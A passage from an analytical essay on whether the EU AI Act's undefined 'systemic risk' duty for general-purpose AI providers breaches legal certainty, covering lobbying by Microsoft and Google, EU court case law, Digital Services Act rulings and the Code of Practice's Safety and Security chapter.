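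Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice* reports that Google had reservations when it signed the code in July 2025, including concerns about departures from EU copyright law and steps that slow approvals. Google did not say that it found the meaning of systemic risk unclear.

### The complaint that the duty is too vague

The clearest version of this complaint predates the first draft of the Code. In *The AIA Code of Practice*, written for CCIA, Wilson Sonsini lawyers Padova and Thess (2024) call the duties on providers "extremely vague" and add that even the Act's annexes leave them "open to a range of interpretations". Among other things, they wanted the Code to include a clear list of systemic-risk domains.

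Their objection covers everything in Articles 53 and 55, including the duty to keep technical documentation, whose contents an annex sets out in some detail. They do not analyse the definition of systemic risk or show that it has several meanings. Their request for a list is stronger evidence of uncertainty, because a provider that could derive the list from the Act would not need one.

Microsoft engaged more closely with the definition. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, which it sent to the German economics ministry on 8 April 2025, it argued that the risks in the Code must be "specific, clear, and assessable at model level". It wanted the drafters to remove harmful manipulation from the risks that every signatory must assess, and gave three reasons:

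- manipulation is not specific to a model's high-impact capabilities;
- it depends heavily on how a company builds the model into a product, so developers can hardly measure it in the model alone;
- Article 5 of the Act already bans manipulative techniques in AI systems.

Microsoft's argument about high-impact capabilities depends on which reading of "specific to" is correct. On the level reading, manipulation counts if the most advanced models are markedly better at it than less advanced ones, and Microsoft gave no evidence either way. Its argument about products is weaker, because Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from a model's use. The final Code kept harmful manipulation among its compulsory risks, and Microsoft signed it despite its objections.

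People who had negotiated the Act also appealed to legal certainty, but to defend a long list of systemic risks. In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), sent in March to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for digital policy, they argue that risks to fundamental rights and democracy are systemic risks, and that narrowing an agreed text through a code "creates legal uncertainty". Microsoft, by contrast, thought that including a contested risk made the rules less clear.

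This disagreement is better evidence for the critics than Meta's refusal is, because well-informed people on both sides derived different lists of risks from the same definition. It is not conclusive, since each side had reasons to prefer its own list, and a court might find that one of them was wrong.

### The complaint that the Code is too prescriptive

Google warned the finance ministry of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules". A week earlier, Microsoft had raised more detailed objections in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*. Under the second draft, providers would be expected to commit a specific percentage of engineering hours to risk assessment and to report every six months on whether they were following their own safety frameworks. Microsoft argued that such rules would lock in methods that were still changing quickly, and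 asked for measures that specify the outcome and let providers choose the method.

Microsoft still found the third draft too detailed. The draft proposed qualifications, such as a PhD, for the people who evaluate models. It would also have required providers to submit capability forecasts and plans for dealing with risks four weeks after notifying the Commission of a model, in most cases before they had finished training it. The drafters also wanted providers to report "near-misses" as well as serious incidents. Microsoft considered the requirement to report near-misses unclear in scope and outside the Act.

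The complaint was also common among trade associations. In May 2025, ten of them asked for a simpler and "less prescriptive" Code in EuroISPA's *Putting Simplification into Action* (2025) and warned that the draft otherwise risked "creating legal uncertainty". The German industry federation BDI complained in *Risks to Europe’s Competitiveness within the General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the draft was both too demanding and gave companies too little guidance.

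Smaller firms sometimes wanted more detail. In *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), its response to the first draft, ACT | The App Association asked for documentation and risk assessment templates. A small company may welcome not having to design its own, though a large developer with a safety team may find a template restrictive.

Google made the same two complaints together in 2026, when it commented on a draft code about labelling AI-generated content. It found many provisions disproportionate or uncertain, and also objected to a prescriptive approach. Labelling is unrelated to systemic risk, so the pairing may be partly a lobbying habit.

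### Whether both complaints can hold

The complaints are compatible because one is about the statute and the other is about the Code. Similarly, a taxpayer could reasonably object both to a tax law that doesn't define "income" and to a voluntary guide from the tax office that requires a receipt for every cup of coffee.

The proposed remedies can add to the uncertainty. If the drafters remove a detailed measure from the Code, a provider has to work out from the Act what to do instead, and critics find the Act vague. Microsoft's preference for outcomes creates the same problem. A rule that requires a certain share of engineering hours is crude, but a company can check whether it has complied. If the rule requires only that risk assessment be adequate, the company has to wait for the AI Office to tell it whether it has complied.

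Padova and Thess wrote in 2024 that a very general code would be of little practical use, while a very detailed one would ignore differences between companies and soon be out of date. They added that frequent revisions would undermine legal certainty, and proposed choosing the level of detail separately for each duty.

It is consistent to want rules that are precise about ends but leave providers free to choose their methods. Such rules could set a closed list of risks and define an acceptable level of risk, so that a company could foresee what it had to achieve. Microsoft's April paper supports part of this position, calling for a clear list of risks and flexible methods.

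The Act does not set a level of risk at which a provider may stop, yet none of the four Microsoft and Google papers proposes one. Nearly every change the two companies asked for would also have reduced their duties. If they had mainly wanted certainty, they would probably have accepted a stricter rule now and then because it was clearer. The objection that the duty is vague may well be right, but the companies' lobbying is better evidence that they wanted lighter duties.

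Their lawyers have been more concerned with the boundary between the Act and the Code. Law firm RPC's *Navigating the AI Act* (2025) treats possible overreach by the Code as the key question and leaves each provider to decide where that boundary lies. RPC also told readers that providers who sign and follow the Code will be deemed to comply with the Act. That goes further than the Act, which gives such a presumption only to harmonised standards. RPC's clients may well overstate the legal effect of signing too.

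By late 2026 the advice had become more practical. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2 December 2026) that supervision was very cooperative until August. He says the AI Office now expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk, and either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If he is right, the AI Office will use the Code to assess even providers that refuse to sign it.

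### What fifteen interviews found

In *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) asked companies how uncertainty changes what they do, since complaints do not show this. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the study, and the German AI Association, an industry body, supported it. In September and October 2025 the researchers held 15 semi-structured interviews, most lasting 38 to 55 minutes, and a workshop with 15 participants. They deliberately chose companies and civil society groups with different backgrounds, in fields such as banking, healthcare and car-making, and grouped the answers into themes.

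Most interviewees supported the Act's aims, but many described uncertainty and, in some cases, fear. Some companies avoided AI uses that the Act classes as high-risk, even when they lost business as a result, and others reported that customers hesitated to adopt AI at all. Extra legal checks slowed development. A maker of medical software said that tenders had begun to require products to meet all legal obligations that might apply now or in the future, which no supplier can realistically promise.

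Hacker, Kilian and Costas describe "calculated non-compliance" by other companies, which put off full compliance until someone is able to supervise them. The head of research at Empion, a recruitment technology firm, complained that companies which took the Act seriously were spending heavily while others ignored it. She also said the requirements were "by no means unfeasible" and that her company had prepared early.

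Only a small part of this concerns general-purpose AI models, and little of it concerns systemic risk. Interviewees who discussed such models mostly worried about fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular use. Their questions were about which firms and models the rules cover rather than what the rules require. BMW asked who takes on duties that only the original developer can fulfil, such as a copyright strategy, when another firm modifies a model enough to become its provider. A small legal technology company could not tell whether adapting a model for each country created a new model and so ended its transition period.

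None of the companies that the study quotes by name has signed the Code or is a leading developer of frontier models. The interviewees were thinking mainly of the high-risk rules, which did not yet apply and which the EU has since postponed. The study cannot separate the effect of vague wording from that of missing supervisors or expense, and it does not estimate the cost of uncertainty. It is decent evidence that uncertainty about the Act makes some European businesses hesitate, but one can only guess whether OpenAI or Google reacts the same way to uncertainty about systemic risk.

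### Deterrence under an uncertain standard

Uncertainty made some companies too cautious and others careless. *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986), a law and economics paper by Richard Craswell and John Calfee, explains how both can happen. When a company does not know exactly what the law requires, extra effort makes punishment less likely, so it has a reason to do more than the law probably demands. But it may also escape punishment after doing little, or face it after doing a lot, which weakens its reason to make an effort at all.

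An example with invented numbers shows how the two effects compete. A provider can spend any amount on reducing a risk, and each unit of effort costs €1 million. If it does less than the law requires, it pays a fine of €20 million. It does not know the required level, but believes that it follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) around 10 units. The standard deviation, which measures the spread of the curve, represents how uncertain the law is. The provider chooses the effort x that minimises its expected cost in millions:

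x + 20 × P(required level > x)

| Standard deviation | Best effort (units) | Chance of falling short | Expected total cost (€m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (level known) | 10.0 | 0% | 10.0 |
| 1 | 12.0 | 2% | 12.5 |
| 4 | 14.7 | 12% | 17.1 |
| 8 | 0 | 89% | 17.9 |

Under moderate uncertainty the provider adds a safety margin, which up to a point grows as the law becomes less clear, but if the uncertainty is great enough the provider makes no effort at all. The best effort is still about 14.5 units at a standard deviation of 6, but it drops to zero just above that. At a standard deviation of 8, the curve is so flat that another €1 million of effort never reduces the expected fine by as much as €1 million, so the provider does nothing and accepts an 89 per cent chance of being fined.

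On these numbers, a code that reduced the standard deviation from 4 to 1 would lower the provider's expected cost by about €4.6 million. Following it would be worthwhile even if some of its measures were needlessly prescriptive, as long as those measures cost less than that. A company could therefore reasonably sign the Code despite objecting to much of it.

When uncertainty is great, the best level of effort depends heavily on the size of the fine. At a standard deviation of 8, a fine of €600 million, the maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, would raise it from zero to about 31 units. If effort costs the largest developers no more than in the example, they are much more likely to overdo compliance than to abandon it.

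Weak enforcement has the opposite effect. If the Commission detected only half of all violations, the expected fine would halve, and the provider would do best to make no effort even at a standard deviation of 1. This fits the interviews, where companies connected non-compliance with the absence of supervisors. Clearer wording would not have helped much in those cases.

Article 101 also differs from the example in two ways that could reduce the pressure to over-comply. It requires intention or negligence, which may spare a provider that misread an unclear rule in good faith. And if the Commission fines small shortfalls lightly, providers gain less from a large safety margin.

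The example also describes doubt about how much effort is enough, but a provider may doubt whether a risk such as discrimination counts at all. Suppose the law requires either 10 units of effort or none. The provider then compares a sure cost of €10 million with €20 million multiplied by the probability that the risk counts. It makes the full effort if it thinks that probability is above 50 per cent, and none if below. If two equally careful companies received slightly different legal advice, one could make the full effort and the other none.

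Besides imposing fines, the Commission can recall a model, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes. Losing the European market could cost a large developer far more than a fine, and a public finding that its model is dangerous could also drive away customers elsewhere. Like a larger fine in the example, both risks would push the provider towards more effort. That extra effort would cost the company money but wouldn't necessarily be wasted, since the public may benefit from a safer model.

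The example leaves out the provider's option of keeping its model out of the EU. Suppose a model would earn €15 million there before compliance costs. If the law were clear, compliance would cost €10 million and the provider would release the model. At a standard deviation of 4, the expected cost is €17.1 million, so the provider would not release it and Europeans would go without it.

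## What legal certainty requires under EU law

A law can be vague enough to cost companies money and still be lawful. The objection's second premise is that EU law requires a duty to be foreseeable if breaching it can lead to a fine. As a general statement this is true, and defenders of the AI Act would hardly deny it. The harder question is how foreseeable the duty must be. In their judgments, the courts state the requirement strictly but apply it with considerable tolerance.

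Two courts in Luxembourg produce this case law. A company that challenges a Commission decision starts in the General Court. The Court of Justice (also called the European Court of Justice) hears appeals on points of law and answers national courts' questions about what EU law means and whether it is valid. National courts cannot declare an EU law invalid themselves.

### The formula

The standard formula for legal certainty goes back to a French customs dispute, the European Court of Justice's *Administration des douanes v Gondrand Frères* (1981). As later judgments word it, rules must be clear and precise so that individuals can "ascertain unequivocally what their rights and obligations are" and act accordingly. A variant in *French Republic v Commission of the European Communities* (1993) requires legislation to be clear and its application foreseeable for everyone concerned. In a case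 about repaying EU subsidies, the European Court of Justice (2007) held that rules must let people know precisely how far their obligations extend.

*Legal Certainty in Tax and Customs Judgments of the Court of Justice* (EC Tax Review) argues that legal certainty matters most where applying a rule has financial consequences. It also finds inconsistencies in how far the principle extends.

The European Court of Justice has decided cases on the basis of this formula, including Van Es Douane Agenten (1996). A 1974 Commission regulation assigned certain goods to subheading 23.04 B of the customs tariff. A new nomenclature later replaced that tariff, with significantly different subheadings in the relevant chapter, but the Commission did not update the regulation. The Court held that the regulation could not apply to goods imported after 1 January 1988, because traders could no longer determine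 its precise scope.

The defect in that case was unusual. The regulation referred to a heading in a list that no longer applied, and apparently interpretation could not match it to the new one. The remedy was also limited, since the regulation became inapplicable only from the date of the change.

### Doubts that interpretation can settle

The European Court of Justice does not read "unequivocally" literally. A literal reading would rule out any law containing a word like "reasonable" or "significant". In *Belgium v Commission* (2005), Belgium asked the Court to annul a Commission regulation on state aid for employment, objecting among other things to its definition of a disadvantaged worker. The definition covered anyone who was under 25, or had finished full-time education within the past two years, and who had never had a regular paid job. Belgium argued that it was unclear whether the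 condition about never having had a job applied to people under 25.

The Court held that it did apply to them, because the provision was meant to help people with no work experience. It found this confirmed by another part of the definition, which listed people under 25 who had been out of work for six of the previous eight months. That entry would have been pointless if everyone under 25 already qualified. The Court also compared the English, French, German, Spanish and Italian versions of another disputed phrase.

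A provision can therefore be legally certain even if its wording allows two readings. If purpose and context favour one of them, the Court adopts that reading and treats the provision as having been clear enough all along. A company that chose the other reading in good faith cannot rely on the principle of legal certainty, though it may still be able to argue that it was not negligent.

The Court also accepted that some uncertainty can be inherent in a rule. In that situation it asked only whether the regulation was so ambiguous that Belgium would find it difficult to resolve its doubts "with sufficient certainty", a much lower standard than "unequivocally". But it tied this approach to "an action of the present kind", in which a member state relied mainly on hypothetical situations. A company that has already been fined can point to a real one, and a court might examine its complaint more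 closely.

Interpretation is easier when a term already has a legal meaning. In 2005 an EU directive required member states to punish discharges of oil and other pollutants from ships if someone caused them with intent, recklessly or by "serious negligence". It defined none of these terms. Tanker owners and other shipping organisations went to the High Court in London, which asked the Court of Justice whether "serious negligence" breached legal certainty. In the European Court of Justice's *Intertanko v Secretary of State for Transport* (2008), the answer was that it did not, for these reasons:

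- the test had to cover an indefinite number of situations that nobody could envisage in advance, so no legislature could have described the conduct in detail;
- all the member states' legal systems already used the concept of negligence, meaning an unintentional breach of a duty of care;
- "serious" negligence could only mean a patent breach of that duty;
- member states had to turn the directive into national law, and the actual definitions of the offences would be in those laws.

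The point about unforeseeable situations would justify almost any open standard, because legislatures tend to use open standards when they cannot list the cases. The other reasons are narrower. Two depend on negligence already having a settled meaning when the EU adopted the term. The last does not hold for most EU regulations, which apply directly, without national law to define their terms. Intertanko therefore supports a new term in a regulation less than its outcome suggests. The Court did not rank its reasons, so it is unclear whether the first would have been enough alone.

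The Court then defined serious negligence itself, as a patent breach of a duty of care that a person should and could have complied with, given his "attributes, knowledge, abilities and individual situation". This definition still leaves a judge plenty to decide in each case, so the Court clearly did not think that legal certainty requires a bright-line rule.

### When a penalty follows

The requirements are stricter when breaking a rule can lead to punishment. Article 49 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights establishes that there can be no crime and no penalty without a law, and that law must clearly define both the offence and the penalty. The Court of Justice treats this principle as a specific expression of legal certainty.

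The test is whether a person can tell from the wording of the provision, if need be with the help of the courts' interpretation, which acts and omissions will make them liable. The European Court of Justice's *Evonik Degussa GmbH v Commission of the European Communities* (2008) is a standard authority for this test. In that case, a chemicals company unsuccessfully contested its fine for taking part in a cartel in methionine, an animal-feed additive.

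This wording is in one way more lenient than the general formula, since it expressly allows for help from the courts and leaves out "unequivocally". But it adds protection because the test is what the person could have known when he acted. If a court later gives the provision a meaning that nobody could reasonably have predicted, an authority cannot use that meaning to punish earlier conduct, even though the provision stays in force.

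It is not entirely settled how much of this applies to Commission fines, which are formally administrative. According to a digest by the law firm Skadden (2015), the General Court has held that the guarantees for criminal matters, including Article 49, need not apply to their full extent in competition cases. The Court of Justice has nevertheless applied the Evonik Degussa test to competition fines without visibly relaxing it. The difference may therefore be small, but a company could not rely on the full criminal standard.

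The courts have required fairly little certainty about the size of penalties. EU competition law caps a fine at 10 per cent of turnover and requires the Commission to consider the gravity and duration of the infringement. Below the cap, the Commission has wide discretion. In Lafarge, the European Court of Justice held that the rules did not breach legal certainty by setting no limit on how far back the Commission may look for earlier infringements when it increases a fine for repeat offending. Skadden also reports a ruling that companies could reasonably foresee the Commission's switch in 2006 to a new method of calculating fines, even if it raised them on average. A challenge is more likely to succeed against the definition of the offence than against the size of the penalty.

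### Grey areas

Sanctions against Russia gave the Court an occasion to explain how much doubt Article 49 allows. An EU regulation of 2014 restricted exports and finance for the Russian oil industry and left member states to set the penalties, which could be criminal. In a case that began in the United Kingdom, the Russian oil company Rosneft argued that several expressions in the regulation were too unclear for this:

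- "waters deeper than 150 metres", because it was unclear from what point to measure the depth;
- "shale", because even geologists disagree about what the term covers;
- "financial assistance";
- "transferable securities", because the ban might or might not extend to new certificates that represented old shares.

In Rosneft (2017), the European Court of Justice rejected the argument, relying on case law from the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which interprets the matching guarantee in the European Convention on Human Rights. In Cantoni v France (1996), a supermarket manager complained about his conviction for selling products that French law reserved for pharmacies. The Strasbourg court accepted that laws have to use general categories, which often leave grey areas. Doubts about borderline cases do not make a provision unlawful if it is sufficiently clear "in the large majority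 of cases".

The Court of Justice noted that the regulation defined transferable securities and gave examples of financial assistance. It cited no definition or examples for "shale" or for the depth of water, but still found that the terms did not make it "impossible for an individual to know" what could make him liable. The general formula, which includes the word "unequivocally", appears only five paragraphs earlier in the judgment. Quoting the formula alone therefore gives a misleading account of the law.

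Rosneft also argued that no state could punish anyone until the Court had clarified the terms. The Court disagreed, because courts may clarify criminal rules gradually as long as their interpretations are reasonably foreseeable. The first person facing a penalty under a new rule cannot object merely because no court has interpreted it yet.

The judgment also indicates that a term can be clear enough to carry criminal penalties even when governments with expert lawyers disagree about its meaning. After finding "financial assistance" clear enough, the Court had to decide whether it included a bank's processing of a payment. The British and Estonian governments and the Commission thought that it did, Rosneft and the German government thought that it did not, and the French government took a position in between. The Court held that it did not.

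This weakens the argument that a rule must be too vague because experts disagree about it. But the Court chose the narrower meaning, so banks that had relied on that meaning had done nothing wrong. The Court did not have to find that anyone had committed a crime by following Germany's reading of the law. If it had chosen the broad meaning, the question of foreseeability would have been much harder.

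The phrase "the large majority of cases" could refer to kinds of conduct or to individual events. Suppose a rule might cover ten kinds of conduct. Nine are clearly covered but come up only once a year each, while the tenth is doubtful and comes up 1,000 times a year. The rule is then clear for 90 per cent of the kinds of conduct but for less than 1 per cent of the events. The Court did not say which it would count, and in Rosneft it had little need to. The choice of measuring point, for instance, would affect only oil projects close to the 150-metre line.

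### Professionals and legal advice

In Rosneft the Court added that a law can be foreseeable even if people need legal advice to assess the consequences of what they do. It expects more of professionals than of other people, and it held AC-Treuhand, a Zurich consultancy, to that standard. The firm organised meetings for producers of heat stabilisers who were fixing prices and sharing out customers, collected their sales data and offered to mediate their disputes. The Commission fined it €174,000 for each of two infringements.

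In *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015), a consultancy challenged fines for services it had provided to a cartel. It argued that the ban on anti-competitive agreements applied only to the parties to a cartel, whereas it sold nothing on the markets concerned. The European Court of Justice accepted that, at the time, no court had held a consultancy liable for such services, but it upheld the fines.

The Court explained that foreseeability depends to a considerable degree on the content of the text, the field it covers, and the number and status of the people it applies to. Professionals are used to proceeding with caution, so a court can expect them to take special care in judging the risks of their work. It held that AC-Treuhand should have expected the outcome, if necessary after taking advice, because the courts already interpreted "agreement" and "concerted practice" broadly. The Court also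 cited a 1980 Commission decision that found a consultancy had infringed the same ban by helping to run a cartel in Italian glass.

This is hard on the firm, because a lawyer advising it in December 1993, when the infringements began, would have found a thirteen-year-old Commission decision and no judgment on the point. According to AC-Treuhand, the Commission accepted in 2003 that pursuing a firm in such a role was to some extent new. It imposed only a symbolic fine in that earlier case.

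However, AC-Treuhand knew that its clients were fixing prices, and nobody doubted that price-fixing was illegal. The only doubt was whether the law also applied to a company that helped them. The judgment is therefore weaker authority for a case in which a company that wants to comply cannot tell what the law prohibits.

### The resulting test

None of these judgments contains a checklist, but together they suggest what a court would ask about a provision that someone considers too vague:

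1. Can a breach lead to a penalty? If so, the offence must have been foreseeable when the person acted.
2. Do the wording, context and purpose of the provision lead to one meaning?
3. If doubt remains, is it inherent in the rule because the legislature could not have listed the cases in advance?
4. Is the provision clear in the large majority of cases, with doubt only at the edges?
5. Could the people it binds, given their expertise and with legal advice, have worked out to a reasonable degree whether it covered their conduct?
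6. If the authority relies on a new interpretation, was that interpretation reasonably foreseeable at the time?

If a provision is unclear in most cases, the provision itself may be invalid. If only the authority's new interpretation was unforeseeable, a company can escape its fine, but the provision still binds everyone. The legislature's inability to list cases in advance helps to justify general wording, but it probably cannot justify a provision that nobody can apply. In Intertanko, after making the point about general wording, the Court also explained what serious negligence meant.

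A challenger also has to be specific. In Belgium v Commission, the Court dismissed one complaint because Belgium had not explained concretely what difficulty a disputed concept caused. A company would do better to point to a particular situation where it could not tell how the law applies than to complain that the law is generally unclear.

### Other complaints that sound similar

Lawyers often plead legal certainty together with the protection of legitimate expectations, as in *AC-Treuhand AG v Commission of the European Communities*, an earlier Court of First Instance case involving the same consultancy. In *Ampafrance*, a value added tax case, the European Court of Justice described the protection of legitimate expectations as the corollary of legal certainty. This principle protects someone who relied on what a public authority led them to expect. The authority must have given "precise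 assurances", according to case law quoted by the tax site VATupdate.

If a regulator told a company by letter that its testing procedure was adequate, and later fined the company for using it, the company would have a good argument from legitimate expectations even if the law had been clear. Without the letter, it would have to argue from the text of the law.

A separate principle limits what the legislature may delegate to the Commission. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a law may let the Commission supplement or amend its non-essential elements, but the legislature must decide the essential ones itself. If a law let the Commission choose freely which industries to regulate, and the Commission published an exact list, every company would know whether it was regulated, but the legislature would still have delegated a decision it had to make itself.

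Belgium complained that the aid regulation did not define "State aid", an argument that came close to confusing the regulation's clarity with the Commission's powers. The Court replied that the Council had given the Commission no power to lay down a binding, general definition. The Commission had therefore acted within its powers, and the missing definition did not breach legal certainty.

Companies also use "legal certainty" to mean predictability in general, including what compliance will cost, how a regulator will use its discretion, and whether the rules will be the same in three years. EU law guarantees rather little of this. In Belgium v Commission, the Court accepted that the Commission could impose stricter conditions on new aid schemes if market developments required them. Applying those conditions retroactively to schemes it had already approved would have undermined legal certainty.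 Carey's complaint that companies know how the AI Act's rules may change, but not what they will become, is partly about predictability in this wider sense.

### The Digital Services Act in court

The closest precedent for the AI Act's duties is the Digital Services Act. It requires providers of very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Article 34 illustrates that term with a list but does not define it. Zalando and Amazon both challenged their designation as very large platforms and lost in the General Court, but neither case produced a ruling that this use of an undefined term satisfies legal certainty. Such a ruling would give the AI Act's defenders a strong argument by analogy.

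Zalando, a German fashion retailer, sells its own stock and also lets other sellers trade on its site through a partner programme. The Commission counted 83.3 million users, as eucrim reports. Zalando argued that only the partner programme was an online platform and that this part had fewer than 45 million users. It also argued that Article 33(1) and (4), which contain the threshold and the designation procedure, breached the principles of legal certainty, equal treatment and proportionality.

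The legal certainty argument concerned how to count users, according to the law firm A&L Goodbody's summary *Zalando v Commission* (2025). Article 24(2) requires platforms to publish their user numbers, but the Commission had not adopted a delegated act setting out a counting method. Zalando complains on its website that some platforms reported visitors while others reported logged-in customers. The General Court dismissed the whole action on 3 September 2025, according to the CJEU's press release *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025).

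The judgment gives some support to the view that a threshold can be certain enough even if the law leaves the method of measurement open. But Zalando's argument was about whether it was covered, so the General Court did not have to decide whether a platform can tell which risks are systemic. After losing, Zalando said its business posed no "systemic risk" and that it would keep pressing for "clearer, less ambiguous definitions", Courthouse News reported.

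In *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission*, which the EU General Court decided on 19 November 2025, Amazon argued that Article 33(1) was unlawful because of the duties that follow from designation. It relied on its Charter rights to private life, freedom of expression, freedom to conduct a business, property and equal treatment. It did not dispute that its store had more than 45 million users. Amazon separately challenged two of the duties that follow from designation, to offer recommendations that do not use profiling (Article 38) and to keep a public archive of advertisements (Article 39).

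Amazon did not include legal certainty among its grounds. The principle came up because the Council argued that Amazon's application was too unclear to assess. The judges recalled that legal certainty requires applicants to state their case coherently, and found that Amazon had done so.

Amazon argued that marketplaces are not a "system" and so cannot give rise to "systemic" risks. From this it concluded that the duties could not achieve their purpose and therefore restricted its business without justification. It did not go on to argue that the term "systemic risk" has no clear meaning.

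The EU General Court agreed that the duties interfered with Amazon's freedom to conduct a business, because they may be costly, affect how a company organises its work, or require difficult technical solutions. But it held that the interference was justified and proportionate (Tar, 2025, *Amazon must follow DSA’s toughest obligations, EU judges rule*). In its view, large platforms could pose systemic risks by distributing illegal content or undermining fundamental rights, including consumer protection (The Brussels Times, *Amazon may remain subject to additional EU regulations, EU Court rules*). The judges evidently could use the term "systemic risk" without a definition, but this only modestly supports the AI Act's defenders, because Amazon had not asked the court to say where the category ends.

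Procedure may partly explain why nobody has tested Article 34 in these cases. A company that contests a decision can also challenge the general rule behind it, but only if the two have a direct legal connection. The Commission argued that a designation had no such connection with the duties in Articles 34 to 43. The General Court admitted Amazon's challenge because it targeted Article 33(1), which the Commission had applied. A platform could more naturally challenge the wording of Article 34 if the Commission fined it for failing to assess a particular risk.

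Zalando announced an appeal to the Court of Justice on the day of its defeat and said that the ruling had not resolved the uncertainty about counting users, according to MLex's *Zalando to challenge EU court ruling upholding VLOP status under DSA* (2025). Amazon also said that it intended to appeal, as AFP's *EU court confirms Amazon subject to bloc's digital rules* (2025) reported. The General Court's judgments stand unless the Court of Justice sets them aside.

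An appeal by Zalando could lead the Court of Justice to rule on legal certainty and the user count. Amazon probably could not raise legal certainty for the first time on appeal. When AC-Treuhand argued that the size of its fine had been unforeseeable, the Court refused to consider the point because the firm had not raised it in the General Court. An appeal by either company is therefore unlikely to settle whether an undefined "systemic risk" is precise enough to support a fine.

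## What the Code of Practice tells providers to assess and mitigate

No court has yet decided which risks of an AI model are systemic. For now, providers get their most detailed guidance from the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) sets out ten commitments for providers of models with systemic risk, and notes that following them is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, includes a statement from the drafters that they expected only about 5 to 15 providers to owe these duties.

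The chapter removes most of the doubt about whether a provider must assess the best-known dangers, such as help with biological weapons. It does much less to settle how much risk is acceptable, because each provider writes most of the criteria for deciding this itself.

### The framework

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how the company will assess and mitigate systemic risks and decide whether a risk is acceptable. The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. It can revise the framework later, but must keep a changelog explaining what it changed and why.

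Before releasing a model, the signatory identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds mitigations and repeats the assessment. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at points it chooses, such as whenever training has used a certain amount of computing power.

### Four risks that every signatory must assess

Under Measure 2.1, a signatory must always include four "specified systemic risks":

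- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, where a model enables attacks or accidents, for instance by making it significantly easier to obtain a weapon;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, where a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, where a model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

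The drafters have already decided that these four risks count as systemic, so a signatory does not have to work out what "specific to" high-impact capabilities means or whether the impact on the Union market is significant.

The descriptions still contain vague terms. A model that writes persuasive adverts can influence many people, and the Code has no test for when this becomes "strategic distortion". But a provider that is unsure can assess the doubtful case as part of a risk it must examine anyway.

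### Looking for other systemic risks

A signatory must also look for systemic risks beyond the four specified ones, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Appendix 1.1 gives examples that signatories "will draw upon", including major accidents, concentration of power, and risks to non-discrimination, privacy, the environment, non-human welfare and democratic processes. The signatory lists possible risks, taking account of past incidents and what it knows about similar models, and then decides which of these risks are systemic.

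The Code offers much less certainty here. Appendix 1.2 sets out three essential characteristics of a systemic risk, but they only repeat the definition in Article 3(65). A recital adds that, in cases of doubt, signatories should interpret the appendix in good faith in light of that definition. These provisions therefore do not help a provider that finds the definition itself unclear.

The appendix also lists six contributing characteristics, such as whether a risk grows with a model's capabilities or reach, materialises quickly, sets off chain reactions or is hard to reverse. Appendix 1.3 adds 37 possible sources of risk, from long-term planning abilities to the number of users. A provider cannot tell from these lists how many contributing characteristics a risk needs or how much weight each one carries. The lists are more useful for catching overlooked risks than for ruling risks out.

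### How discrimination left the compulsory list

The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, named large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk alongside weapons and cyberattacks. By the third draft, in March 2025, discrimination was no longer among the risks that every signatory had to assess. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, based an example framework on the third draft, and it covers the same four risks as the final Code. The negotiators' letter of protest to Virkkunen also dates from March 2025.

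The final text partly reversed that change. Signatories must now draw on the fundamental-rights examples when they compile their list of risks, but they can still conclude that none of those risks is systemic. A provider that planned its compliance in late 2024 could reasonably have hired people to test for discrimination, then learned four months later that it might not need them.

The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also dropped key performance indicators, which would have provided a way to check whether a company had kept its commitments, and said not to expect them in the final version. Instead, it had more precise reporting commitments that required providers to explain more.

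### Analysing each risk

For every risk on its final list, the signatory develops scenarios of how harm could occur, gathers outside evidence and tests the model. It then estimates how likely and severe the harm is. The number of scenarios and their level of detail only have to be "appropriate".

The requirements for testing are more definite. Evaluators must try at least as hard to draw out a model's dangerous abilities as a realistic attacker would. They should have at least 20 business days for most tests. The suggested qualifications for evaluators still include a PhD, despite Microsoft's objection, but three years of directly relevant work also counts. A signatory must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless it has searched early and found nobody qualified, or the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed.

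Many of these duties require at least the "state of the art". The glossary defines this as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond what providers already accept as best practice. A testing method that satisfied the Code in 2025 may therefore no longer satisfy it in 2027, and a signatory has to keep up with the research to know whether its methods still comply.

The signatory also chooses the format of its estimate. It may call a risk "moderate", place it on a grid of probability and impact, or give ranges in percentages and euros. One company's "moderate" is hard to compare with another's percentage. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published by the AI governance research group GovAI in October 2026, reports this problem even for one of the four compulsory risks. Providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats,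 and have "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate and document biological risks.

### Deciding what is acceptable

Neither Article 55 nor the Code specifies when a provider has done enough to assess and mitigate systemic risk. Under Measure 4.1, each signatory defines its own acceptance criteria and justifies how those criteria ensure that the risk is acceptable.

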